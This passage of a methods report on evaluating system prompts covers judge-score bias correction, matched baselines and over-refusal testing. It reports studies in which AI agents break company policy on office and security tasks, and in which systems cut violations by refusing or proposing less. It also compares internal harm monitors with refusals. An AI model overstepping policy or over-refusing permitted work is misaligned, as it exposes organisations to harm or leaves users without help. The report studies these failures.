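The items people label must be chosen at random. Arawjo simulated people labelling a biased selection, such as only the suspicious items. The corrected tests still had an average false-positive rate of about 5% to 6%, but the worst-case rate was 22% for the paired t-test and 59% for the Friedman test, which compares rankings. A developer who deliberately labels more flagged outputs has to include the sampling weights in the calculation, which Arawjo's software doesn't yet support.

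### When a correction gives the wrong sign

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied how corrections fail when a judge handles two models differently. He proposes trusting a corrected comparison only if *J* is reasonably high for each model and Δ*J*, the difference between the two values, is close to zero.

In simulations, one model was truly 5 points better, and the judge's *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction gave a more biased estimate of the difference than the raw scores did, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, produced intervals that contained the true difference about as often as intended.

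Fiedler then used real answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, whose correct answers are known. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference, with 95% intervals, for two LLM judges.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large (points) | Judge: Gemma 4 31B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
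| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores and the shared correction both put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence but gave intervals roughly 100 points wide. Only prediction-powered inference gave the difference the correct sign, but its estimates were about three times too high. When Fiedler doubled the number of labels, both prediction-powered intervals missed the true difference.

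The checks clearly showed that both judges were weak on Gemma 3's answers. *J* was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers. When a judge is this weak, prediction-powered inference depends almost entirely on the labelled questions, so an unlucky split between labelled and test questions may explain why its estimates were too high.

A shared correction can mislead even when Δ*J* is small. On mathematics questions, the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the interval for Δ*J* included zero with both judges. The shared correction still gave a difference of −8.9 points with Mistral Large and −5.7 with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero.

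Part of the problem is that *J* adds the two error rates. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 on the baseline, but a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 1 on the prompted system. *J* is 0.8 for both, so Δ*J* is zero. But the detector wrongly flags 10% of the baseline's compliant outputs and none of the prompted system's, and it misses 10% of the baseline's violations and 20% of the prompted system's. If both systems have the same true violation rate, their flagged rates differ by 10 points, whatever that rate is. A system prompt that makes answers vaguer and shorter could easily produce this pattern. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, which is more informative than Δ*J* when testing a system prompt.

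### High agreement and false findings

Many researchers check an LLM judge against a sample of human labels, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the raw judge scores. They reason that the judge can replace human labelers if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. This sounds reassuring because Landis and Koch's widely used scale calls a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

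Agreement with people is useful for rejecting a bad detector, but it doesn't show whether the detector's errors are the same for both systems. In the running example, the detector agrees with people on 90% of outputs from the two systems combined, with a kappa of 0.68, but it still makes a useless system prompt look 11.6 points better than the baseline.

Arawjo simulated thousands of comparisons in which there was no true difference, varying both the judge's bias towards one condition and its random noise. On yes-or-no labels, higher kappa meant fewer false positives. But in one setting with a strong bias, the false-positive rate was about 37% even with a kappa of 0.81, compared with the intended 5%. The rate stayed at 5% when the simulated judge had no bias, so a kappa of 0.81 doesn't always imply a 37% rate.

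On five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because random noise lowers agreement but also makes the judge's bias less likely to produce a statistically significant result. Reducing the noise raises agreement and makes the bias easier to mistake for a real effect.

Arawjo also tested the methods on four collections of real judge scores. Depending on the test, uncorrected analyses found false differences 57% to 97% of the time, and corrected analyses did so 4% to 6% of the time. These tests were deliberately harsh because each group's scores came from a different judge. The problem should be smaller for a developer who uses the same judge for both systems.

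A more realistic demonstration used 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had given the topics nearly equal average scores, between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, and the differences weren't significant (*p* = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six LLM judges and checked them against the raters on 30 random essays per topic, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.66. A test on the raw judge scores still found a difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

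After correction with the 120 human labels, the p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random selections of essays, the test found a difference 5% of the time. Arawjo chose these topics because their true scores were very similar, so the case shows that a careful procedure can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens in published research.

The bias can also hide an improvement. In a simulated test of a system prompt with two dozen rules for plain writing, the new prompt truly raised quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but made answers shorter, and the judge favoured long answers. On 60 test prompts, the new prompt scored 0.08 points lower before correction. After correction with 15 human labels per condition, the estimated improvement was 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, which did not reveal the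 bias. But correction doesn't always change the conclusion of so small a test. It did so only about 63% of the time when Arawjo repeated the simulation 60 times.

### Labelling every output

The pharmacy's original test produced 40 outputs, which a pharmacist could read in under an hour. For a test of that size, validating and correcting a detector would take more work than reading every output. Arawjo likewise recommends combining people and judges only when the full set is too large or costly for people to label.

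People can also label much larger tests. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, gave five recent models 120 office tasks, such as sharing a folder with a new colleague. In 60 of the tasks, doing what the user asked would break company policy, for example because one file in the folder was only for human resources. The standard system prompt told the models to be fast and proactive. A second version added the company's general rules but not facts such as which files were restricted. For each version, people reviewed all 600 records of what the models did.

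On the risky tasks, the number of violations fell from 286 to 122 out of 300.

| Model | Violations without the rules (of 60) | Violations with the rules (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |

Even the smallest of these drops is hard to explain by chance. GPT-5.4 nano avoided a violation on only one risky task without the rules, so the rules can have caused at most one new violation. They therefore either prevented eight violations and caused none, or prevented nine and caused one. Both splits give an exact p-value below 0.03. But the 300 results come from only 60 different tasks, so they provide less information about other office tasks than results from 300 different tasks would.

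Wu and Gong also ran a keyword detector on the records from the standard system prompt. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 296 compliant records and caught only 122 of the 304 violations, a sensitivity of 40%. If its error rates had stayed the same with the rules added, it would have shown a drop of about 21 points instead of the 55 that people found.

Reading the records also showed that the type of task did not always predict whether a model would commit a violation. With the standard system prompt, models avoided the violation in 14 records of risky tasks and committed one in 18 records of supposedly safe tasks. Labels based only on the type of task would have been wrong for these 32 records, or 5.3% of the 600.

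Full human labelling still leaves some uncertainty. The labels reflect the judgement of a small group of reviewers, and the main figures come from a single run, although repeated runs of some models with the standard system prompt gave nearly the same counts. The paper is also inconsistent about its second condition, which added the rules. It says several times that people reviewed all 600 records from that condition, but one passage says the analysis used the original logs and was secondary to the reviewed results.

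The reviewers' labels also record only whether a model broke a policy, so the fall from 286 to 122 doesn't show how much useful work the models still did. To measure over-refusal, the reviewers would have needed a second label for whether the model completed the permitted part of each task.

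## What makes a baseline equivalent

Correct labels can show that two systems differ, but not why. Suppose a pharmacist labels every output, the prompted system commits fewer violations than the plain model, and the developer credits the prompt's rule against stating doses. If the prompted system also ran on a newer version of the model, the new version may account for most of the reduction.

For a given claim, a baseline is equivalent if it differs from the prompted system only in what the claim credits for the improvement. Let *r* be 1 for a system with the rule and 0 for one without it, let *z* stand for everything else about the system, and let *p*(*r*, *z*) be the violation rate. The measured drop is then

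*p*(0, *z*₀) − *p*(1, *z*₁) = [*p*(0, *z*₀) − *p*(1, *z*₀)] + [*p*(1, *z*₀) − *p*(1, *z*₁)]

where *z*₀ describes the baseline and *z*₁ the prompted system. The first bracket is the effect of the rule, and the second is the effect of all the other differences between the systems. If *z*₀ and *z*₁ are the same, the second bracket is zero. Otherwise it is a bias that extra test prompts can't reduce.

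What has to match depends on the claim. The baseline for "Our assistant is safer than our competitor's" can run on another company's model, because the claim compares whole products. Testing "This system prompt makes our assistant safer" requires the same model in both systems, so that a difference between models isn't mistaken for an effect of the prompt. The baseline's own prompt also matters. Wu and Gong's standard system prompt told models to be fast and proactive, so the fall from 286 violations to 122 is the effect of adding company rules to that instruction. The same rules might prevent fewer violations in a model without it.

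### Features to match

| Feature | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Model and version | A newer model may break the rule less often without any system prompt |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature | A low temperature can hide violations that occur in a minority of runs |
| Output limit | A low limit can cut off an answer before the violation or before the useful part |
| Tools | An assistant that can transfer customers to a pharmacist has an easy way to comply |
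| Test prompts | One system may get easier questions |
| Computation | More reasoning or more attempts can improve almost any system |
| Tuning effort | One system may be the best of 30 drafts and the other a first attempt |
| Scoring | The detector's errors may differ between the systems |

Matching the model is hard when a developer wants to know whether a system prompt can replace safety training. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B is a small reasoning model with little safety training, and RealSafe-R1-8B is a similar model with much more. Both descend from DeepSeek-R1, but the first builds on Qwen3 and the second on Llama 3.1. If a developer gives the DeepSeek model a safety prompt and compares its refusals with RealSafe's, the result mixes the effects of the prompt, the safety training and the different base models. A cleaner test would use one model before and after safety training, with and without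 the prompt at each stage.

An output limit can make this worse, even if it is the same for both models. Reasoning models often write a great deal before they answer. If the limit cuts off the DeepSeek model before it answers more often than it cuts off RealSafe, the DeepSeek model will score lower on a test of ability, even on questions it had nearly solved. The developer should count how many answers the limit cut off in each system and raise the limit until there are almost none.

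Tuning effort is easy to overlook because the final text doesn't show it. A held-out test set removes the luck from a winning score, but not the real benefit of the extra work. In the earlier example, eight candidate system prompts had true compliance rates averaging 60%, and the one that scored best on 320 test prompts had a true rate of 66%. If the developer tries only one version of an equally good rival method, the chosen system prompt will have a real lead of about 6 points, due entirely to the number of attempts. Both methods should get the same number of drafts, the same development prompts and about the same amount of the developer's time.

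### Four baselines for a system prompt

The most common baseline is the plain model, but a comparison with it supports only a weak claim. In this invented example, the pharmacy's full system prompt has a violation rate of 15%, and the developer compares it with four baselines.

| Baseline | Violation rate | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40% | Whether the system prompt is better than nothing |
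| Neutral system prompt of equal length | 33% | Whether its content matters, beyond its presence and length |
| One-line instruction | 18% | Whether the rest of the text adds anything to the bare rule |
| Best existing method, tuned as hard | 14% | Whether the system prompt is worth choosing over the alternatives |

The headline drop is 25 points. A neutral text produces a 7-point drop, so the content of the system prompt accounts for the other 18. The single sentence "Never state a dose for a prescription medicine" produces a 22-point drop, so everything else the developer wrote adds 3. The best existing method, which might be a filter that blocks any answer containing a dose, does slightly better than the new system prompt. All four comparisons are correct, but an announcement that reports only the first would mislead readers about what the developer had achieved.

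A test also needs more prompts when the baseline performs closer to the system being tested. Detecting the 25-point difference from the plain model takes 37 test prompts under the earlier formula. Detecting the 3-point difference between the full system prompt and the one-line instruction takes about 1,300 if the two disagree on 15% of test prompts. A developer with a few dozen test prompts can therefore show at most that the system prompt is better than no system prompt.

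A neutral system prompt should have a similar layout to the real one and about as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It could describe the pharmacy's opening hours and history but shouldn't mention safety, tone or the length of answers. The developer should write several such prompts, because any one may have an unexpected effect.

### The same rules in two models

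The result also depends on the model the baseline runs on. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested models that help security analysts respond to cyberattacks. Two models were given 200 real incidents from a financial-sector organisation and asked to choose a response from five possible actions, such as isolating a computer from the network. A fixed program then checked each response against the organisation's rules.

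Each model received every incident twice, once with a section of operational rules and once with that section empty. The catalogue, temperature, output limit and scoring were the same in both conditions. The rules were in the user's message instead of the system prompt, but the comparison works the same way.

| Model | Plans with a violation, no rules section | Plans with a violation, rules section | Analysts' actions included, no rules section | Analysts' actions included, rules section |
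|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% | 81.0% | 74.0% |

The same text raised Claude's violation rate by 51 percentage points, to 87%, and lowered GPT's by 7. Both changes are statistically significant, although Barbieri and colleagues call GPT's borderline. In three repeats of the experiment, the program had to correct between 54.9% and 56.1% of all plans, but those percentages pool both models and both conditions, so they don't show how stable Claude's 87% was. A developer who tested only GPT would have recommended the text, even though it more than doubled Claude's violation rate.

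The experiment doesn't explain why this happened. Every violation was a proposal to take an action that needed approval when the record showed none, and 431 of the 466 were proposals to restore a computer to service. The rules name that action, and the mention alone may have led Claude to propose it more often. A control text that named the same actions without giving rules about them would test this. The baseline already included the catalogue, which marked the actions that needed approval, so the comparison measures the effect of repeating the policy in more detail.

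Barbieri's team also reports that the human analysts who handled these incidents had no violations, but this baseline is not equivalent in scoring. The researchers had no approval logs, so they inferred approval from the same conversion that turned the analysts' records into catalogue actions. That conversion covers isolating a computer, and the analysts never restored one, so they could hardly have scored anything but zero. The models had 35 violations for isolating a computer, which is also the number of times they proposed it when the analysts had not done it. The score therefore largely measures departure from what the analysts did.

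### One agent against several

Computation is hardest to match when the prompted system makes several calls to a model. A multi-agent system gives different calls different roles, such as planner and critic, and passes messages between them. It usually generates far more text than a single call, and the extra text may improve its results regardless of the roles.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both kinds of system the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before its final answer. They had a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do at least as well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that agents pass on. Since *M* is made from *C*, it can't contain more information about the answer:

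*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect single agent could always write the messages itself and answer from them. Real models don't use everything in view perfectly, so the theory leaves room for multi-agent systems to win in practice.

The researchers ran four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. In the sequential system, a planner splits the question into steps, a separate call handles each step, and a final call writes the answer. The table shows average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set.

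| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but incorrectly in the sequential system, and the reverse happened on 72 questions (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). For Qwen3 30B, the counts were 96 and 60 (p ≈ 0.005). The single agent's advantage over the sequential system is therefore real for these models and questions, but its lead over debate almost disappears at the highest limit. With no limit, a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% in the sequential system.

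Systems with the same token limit can use different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3's single agent used about 1,300 on one question set, and its debates used about 4,100. This difference favours the multi-agent system, which makes its failure to beat the single agent more convincing. The counts also leave out the prompts, and a multi-agent system has to read many more of those.

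Even the token limit is unreliable on Gemini. Google's documentation describes it as a guide, and each model has its own minimum. With a nominal limit of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% in the sequential system and 36.8% as a single agent. Its reported use was 281 tokens in the sequential system and 84 as a single agent. A system that makes several calls probably gets the minimum several times. On the two openly released models, where both systems stayed within 100 tokens, the sequential system led by only 0.7 to 3.4 points.

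The reported token counts are also hard to check. At a limit of 10,000 tokens, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 1,690 thinking tokens per question, but the visible reasoning came to only about 360 tokens. Tran and Kiela suspect that the count includes reasoning the service never displays. They therefore compare systems by the limit they requested, the only quantity they could control.

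The wording of the single agent's prompt can also change which architecture scores higher. The usual instruction told the agent to be as succinct as possible. A second version told it to look for ambiguities and weigh at least two interpretations before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, the second version raised accuracy on one question set from 33.1% to 35.4% and lowered it on the other from 55.1% to 48.4%. The sequential system scored 50.7% on that other set, so the single agent was 4.4 points ahead with the usual instruction and 2.3 points behind with the second version. The lesson from the section on choosing between wordings therefore applies to baselines too.

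Tran and Kiela also damaged the model's reasoning text before it wrote its answer, to look for conditions that favour several agents. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, Qwen3's single agent led 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the sequential system led 22.5% to 20.0%. A claim that one agent is enough therefore holds only while the model can make good use of its own reasoning.

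### Debate against working alone

In a debate, several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of ten copies over three rounds, with a final vote. They compared these teams with a single answer from one copy and with two better baselines. In one, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others'. In the other, each copy saw explanations from nine copies that had worked on unrelated problems. The table shows accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers.

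| Model | Single answer | Debate | Revising alone | Irrelevant explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy compared with a single answer, but it was slightly less accurate than ten copies of Qwen working alone and used 3.4 times as many tokens as they did. A developer who tested debate only against the single answer would have attributed the gain to the exchange of arguments, when it came from revising and voting.

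Revising accounted for much of this for Qwen. After the first round, at least one of its ten copies had the right answer on only 39.7% of problems, so no vote on the first answers could have reached 61%. This is a little surprising given earlier work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models had difficulty correcting themselves, which became an argument for letting them review each other. The newer results suggest that, for these small models, review by other copies doesn't help much either.

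The irrelevant explanations serve the same purpose as a neutral system prompt of equal length. They cut Ministral's accuracy by 17 points compared with revising alone, so extra text can lower accuracy. On Qwen, they worked better than relevant explanations. The lengths matched only roughly, since Qwen read about 30% less text in this condition than in the debate. The explanations were also sound reasoning about other problems, so they may have taught the model something useful. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest using random or shuffled text in future.

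They also gave one copy ten times the usual output limit and report that it matched or beat debate at a fraction of the cost, including a 6-point gain for Qwen on a set of hard science, logic and accounting questions. But they changed the instructions along with the limit. The usual instructions were to answer concisely in at most four lines, while the new ones were to work carefully and double-check calculations. The result shows that one agent with a higher limit and better instructions can compete with a debate, but not how much the higher limit contributed. Testing the new instructions with the old limit, and the old instructions with the new limit, would separate the two effects.

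The output limit probably explains some of Ministral's fall from 48.3% to 20.7% on the mathematics questions, so the fall is weak evidence that debate harms reasoning. In pilot tests on the science, logic and accounting questions, 82.2% of its debate answers were unusable because they ran past a limit of 350 tokens. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 for those questions but kept it at 350 for mathematics. If the token counts for the mathematics debates cover the last round, as their size suggests, Ministral's answers averaged 338 tokens, and many must have hit the limit.

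The paper lists identical output totals for both revising baselines in all six combinations of model and question set, which is hard to believe if they were separate experiments. It also calculates its margins of error as if three runs of each question were three different questions, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are. The results for Qwen on GSM-Hard, with 1,017 problems, are the most reliable.

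### Complex systems and fixed budgets

Existing methods are a stronger baseline than a single answer, but beating them doesn't show which part of a new system caused the improvement. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) introduces DOLORES, an agent that breaks a task into small pieces and gives each one to a program, a separate model call or another copy of itself. Across four benchmarks, it beat the strongest competing method by 24.8% on average. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it also beat all the competitors running on a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family in more than half of the comparisons.

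Beating systems that use a larger model is a demanding test, because the difference in size favours the baseline. But a smaller model can still use more computation if it makes many more calls. DOLORES also receives worked examples based on how people broke down similar tasks. To attribute the result to its method of decomposition, a researcher would have to give the competitors equally helpful examples and a comparable number of tokens. Without those controls, the 24.8% supports only a claim about DOLORES as a whole.

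*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can change the size of a result. Its system uses five agents to solve engineering problems, and a coordinator can send a failed solution back to whichever agent seems responsible. On 53 problems, the system produced workable solutions 50.9% to 75.5% of the time, depending on the model, which is about seven times the rate of earlier methods. Compared with a version in which the agents work in a fixed order, the coordinator improved the rate by only a little more than 10% on average.

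The sevenfold gain describes the whole system. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the coordinator adds, but it is much less certain. If two systems get different results on a fifth of the problems, the smallest difference that a test of 53 problems can reliably detect is about 16 percentage points.

EngiAgent's design also raises an objection to equal budgets. A system that repairs its mistakes needs little computation on easy problems and a lot on hard ones. A fixed budget could stop it halfway through a repair, while a simpler system would waste the same budget. An equal-budget test would then compare the two under conditions that nobody would choose in practice.

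This is a good argument against requiring both systems to use the same amount of computation, but researchers can still set the same maximum for both and let each stop early. The simpler system should also get a sensible way to use what is left, such as another attempt whenever a checker rejects its answer. If the repairing system still does better, its way of choosing repairs deserves some credit. Researchers who want to compare the systems as people would actually use them can let the amount of computation differ, as long as they report it alongside accuracy. Similarly, if the pharmacy's prompted system drafts an answer and then checks it in a second call, the plain model should get a second call too.

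### Refusals and usefulness

Two systems can match in all of these features and still differ in how much they do for the user. An assistant that refuses everything never breaks a rule, so it has fewer violations than any useful baseline.

A milder form of this may explain GPT-5.2's improvement in *SOCpilot*. The rules lowered its violation rate by 7 points, but the share of the analysts' actions that its plans included also fell by 7 points. About 81% of the actions it proposed matched the analysts' with or without the rules, so its choices became no more accurate, and it seems to have proposed fewer actions of every kind.

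Over-refusal tests such as XSTest measure how often a system refuses requests it should accept. OR-Bench is a larger collection of acceptable requests that a cautious model may refuse, such as one for a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter. It also includes toxic requests that a model should refuse.

The pharmacy needs its own benchmark, because a general one won't show whether the assistant has stopped answering questions about medicines. The most informative requests come close to breaking the rule but don't, such as "Should I keep insulin in the fridge?" or "What are the side effects of warfarin?" The developer should also include a random sample of ordinary messages to find out how often the assistant would refuse customers unnecessarily. Labellers should judge whether each answer helped, since a vague reply can be as useless as a refusal.

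### Comparing at the same refusal rate

A system that has fewer violations than the baseline and refuses fewer allowed requests is better on both counts. More often, a new system prompt reduces violations but increases refusals, and the developer has to find out whether it does anything that a stricter baseline wouldn't.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares monitors that read a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests with the model's own refusals. A monitor flags requests that score above a threshold, so it can catch more harmful requests simply by flagging more requests overall. For each model, the researchers therefore set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. They then compared the share of harmful requests that each method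 caught.

At this matched rate, monitors that read the model just before it began its reply caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's refusals. Some of the 12-point gain came from the scoring, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases and missed replies that refused in other words. Mishra and colleagues also found that the gain was largest for monitors that tracked the model's decision to refuse. Matching the false alarms made the comparison fair in one respect, but it did not correct for the refusals that the phrase search missed.

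A system prompt has no threshold to adjust, but the developer can write a lenient and a strict version of the baseline.

| System | Allowed requests refused | Dose questions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system prompt | 20% | 10% |
| One-line instruction, lenient | 5% | 24% |
| One-line instruction, strict | 30% | 8% |

Using the strict instruction in a random 60% of conversations and the lenient one in the rest gives a refusal rate of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20%, the same as the full system prompt's. The violation rate of this mixture is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 24 = 14.4%, so the full system prompt is 4.4 points better at the same refusal rate. A comparison with the lenient version alone would have shown a gain of 14 points, but the developer could have achieved most of that by mixing in the strict instruction. The developer can calculate the mixture's rates from the results for the two versions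 without running it.

### Showing that usefulness has not fallen too far

Sometimes the developer only wants to claim that the system prompt reduces violations without making the assistant much less useful. The developer can then apply the one-sided test from the discussion of non-significant results to usefulness instead of violations. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and its margin is the largest acceptable loss of usefulness.

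Suppose the pharmacy runs both systems on 300 allowed requests. The prompted system fails to help on 12 that the plain model handled, and helps on 4 that the plain model didn't. The measured loss is 8/300, or 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.077, so the developer could report "no significant loss of usefulness". But the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the loss is 2.7 + 1.645 × 1.3, or about 4.8 points, so the system prompt passes if the margin is 5 points but not if it is 3.

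The margin should reflect how often customers make each kind of request. In the report's first section, one message in fifty asked about a dose. If a system prompt lowers the violation rate on those messages by 25 percentage points, it prevents five violations per 1,000 messages. A 5-point loss of usefulness on the other 980 would leave 49 more customers without help. The pharmacy may accept ten unhelpful answers to prevent one dangerous one, but it should make that choice before it sees the results.

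For 80% power, the number of allowed requests needed is about

*N* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ² / (margin − true loss)²

where σ² is the variance of the paired difference, as before. The table assumes that the two systems differ in usefulness on 6% of allowed requests.

| Margin (points) | Requests needed if there is no true loss | Requests needed if the true loss is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 46 |
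| 5 | 148 | 231 |
| 3 | 412 | 926 |

As before, the formula is too optimistic for the smallest tests. A tight margin also quickly requires many more samples if the system prompt slightly reduces performance, as most restrictive ones probably do.

The assistant has to pass both tests, one for violations and one for usefulness, to support a claim that it is safer and still useful. Each test can keep the usual 0.05 level, because a false claim would require the assistant to pass a test it should have failed. But if each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an assistant that meets both standards passes both tests only 64% of the time. Planning each test for 90% power raises this to 81%.

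## How to design a stronger comparison

The pharmacy's developer now wants a result that can support a public claim. The developer can combine the remedies described so far into one protocol. Their order matters because the developer should make each decision before seeing anything that could influence it.

### The claim, the test prompts and the arms

The developer first writes down the claim that, when customers ask about doses of prescription medicines, the new system prompt makes the assistant state a dose less often without making it much less useful. They also choose the smallest improvement that would matter. Suppose the plain model's violation rate was about 20% in an early trial on messages from the chat logs, and the pharmacy would adopt the system prompt only if it halved that rate. The developer chooses this threshold before the test because it determines how large the test must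 be, and because someone who chooses it after seeing the results can always pick one that the results support.

Next the developer defines the population, here all dose questions from the past three months, and samples from it at random. A search for "mg" or "dose" would miss indirect questions, so a person has to read random messages and pick out the ones about doses. The developer removes personal details, keeps at most one question per customer to avoid clusters, and draws a separate development set for tuning. A colleague keeps the final test prompts where the writer of the system prompt can't see them.

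The developer then chooses the arms, which are the versions of the system that the test will compare. The pharmacy's test has four: the plain model, a one-line instruction, the full system prompt and a neutral system prompt of the same length as the full one. All four use the same model version, temperature and output limit. The developer chooses the arms before setting the sample size because each extra comparison requires more test prompts.

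### The number of test prompts

Suppose the full system prompt fixes violations on 13% of dose questions and causes new ones on 3%. The variance of the paired difference is 0.13 + 0.03 − 0.10² = 0.15. By the earlier formula, 80% power requires 7.85 × 0.15/0.10², or about 118 test prompts.

The developer wants to compare the full system prompt with each of the other three arms. Splitting the 5% error rate equally among the three comparisons gives each a significance level of 0.0167, which raises the factor from 7.85 to 10.47 and the required sample to about 157 test prompts. With 157 prompts, the exact test has a power of only about 0.75, and it needs about 170 to reach 0.80. The developer draws 180 in case a few are faulty.

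If the system prompt fixed 16% and broke 6%, the same 10-point improvement would require 220 test prompts instead of 157.

A test of this size can detect a 10-point advantage over any of the three baselines but would probably miss a 3-point advantage over the one-line instruction.

The developer can also avoid splitting the error rate by ranking the three comparisons in advance, testing them in that order at the full 0.05 level, and stopping at the first one that isn't significant. This still limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% and needs only about 130 test prompts. But if the first comparison isn't significant, the developer can't make any claim about the other two.

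To test usefulness, the developer uses the one-sided test from the previous section, with a margin of 5 points. If the true loss is 1 point, the test requires about 231 allowed requests, which the developer rounds up to 240.

### The budget

The budget below assumes that one in fifty customer messages asks about a dose and a reader needs five seconds to sort each message. Two people label each output, taking a minute each, and a third spends a minute settling each disagreement, which occurs on one output in ten. All four arms run on the allowed requests, but people label only the outputs of the plain model and the full system prompt.

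| Task | Quantity | Runs | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find dose questions in the logs | 9,000 messages | 0 | 12.5 |
| Test dose questions | 180 in four arms | 720 | 25.2 |
| Test allowed requests | 240 in four arms, 480 outputs labelled | 960 | 16.8 |
| Total | | 1,680 | 54.5 |

The runs cost about $34 at two cents each, so nearly all of the expense is human work. Giving both tests 90% power would take about 215 dose questions and 320 allowed requests.

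A violation detector would not save time here. Suppose people label 100 dose outputs per arm, and the detector's labels have a squared correlation of 0.53 with theirs. The developer would then need about 440 dose questions to match the precision of 170 questions for which people had labelled every output. Labelling the dose outputs would take 14 hours instead of 25, but finding the questions would take 31 hours instead of 12.5. With a squared correlation of 0.4, 100 human labels per arm could not match that precision however many questions the developer added, because they would be equivalent to at most 167 labels. A detector is more useful when test prompts are easy to find and labelling is slow.

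### Freezing, running and reporting

The developer freezes all four arms before the main run. If the plan includes a detector, the arms must be frozen before anyone validates it, because a later edit could change the style of the outputs and therefore the detector's errors. A first check on development-set outputs shows whether the detector is worth using. The detector's final error rates come from a random sample of each arm's outputs in the main run.

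Before the main run, a short trial of every arm on a few development prompts will catch cut-off answers and missing logs. In the main run, the developer takes one test prompt at a time and runs all four arms on it in random order. If the plain model ran on Monday and the full system prompt on Friday, an unannounced change by the model's provider in between could look like an effect of the system prompt.

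People then label the shuffled outputs without knowing which arm they came from, and the developer runs the planned analysis. Suppose the full system prompt fixes 23 of the plain model's 36 violations and adds 5. Violations fall from 20% to 10%, with an exact p-value of 0.0009. The Bonett–Price interval, widened for three comparisons, runs from 3 to 17 points. The developer can claim a reduction, but not one of at least 10 points, even though the test was designed around that figure.

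The report should include the text of every arm, the model version and settings, the counts of fixed and new violations for each comparison, the result on allowed requests, and the number of drafts tried during development. If the pharmacy also publishes the label for each test prompt, others can repeat the analysis.

### Registering the plan

As Miller argued in 2024, evaluations are experiments. Researchers in many fields preregister their experiments by recording the aims, methods and analysis before they collect data. In its plan, the pharmacy would state the claim, the arms, the sample size, the significance test, the margin that would count as useful and the rule for excluding faulty test prompts. It should also specify how labellers will treat empty or cut-off answers, since a developer could otherwise choose whichever treatment gives the result they want.

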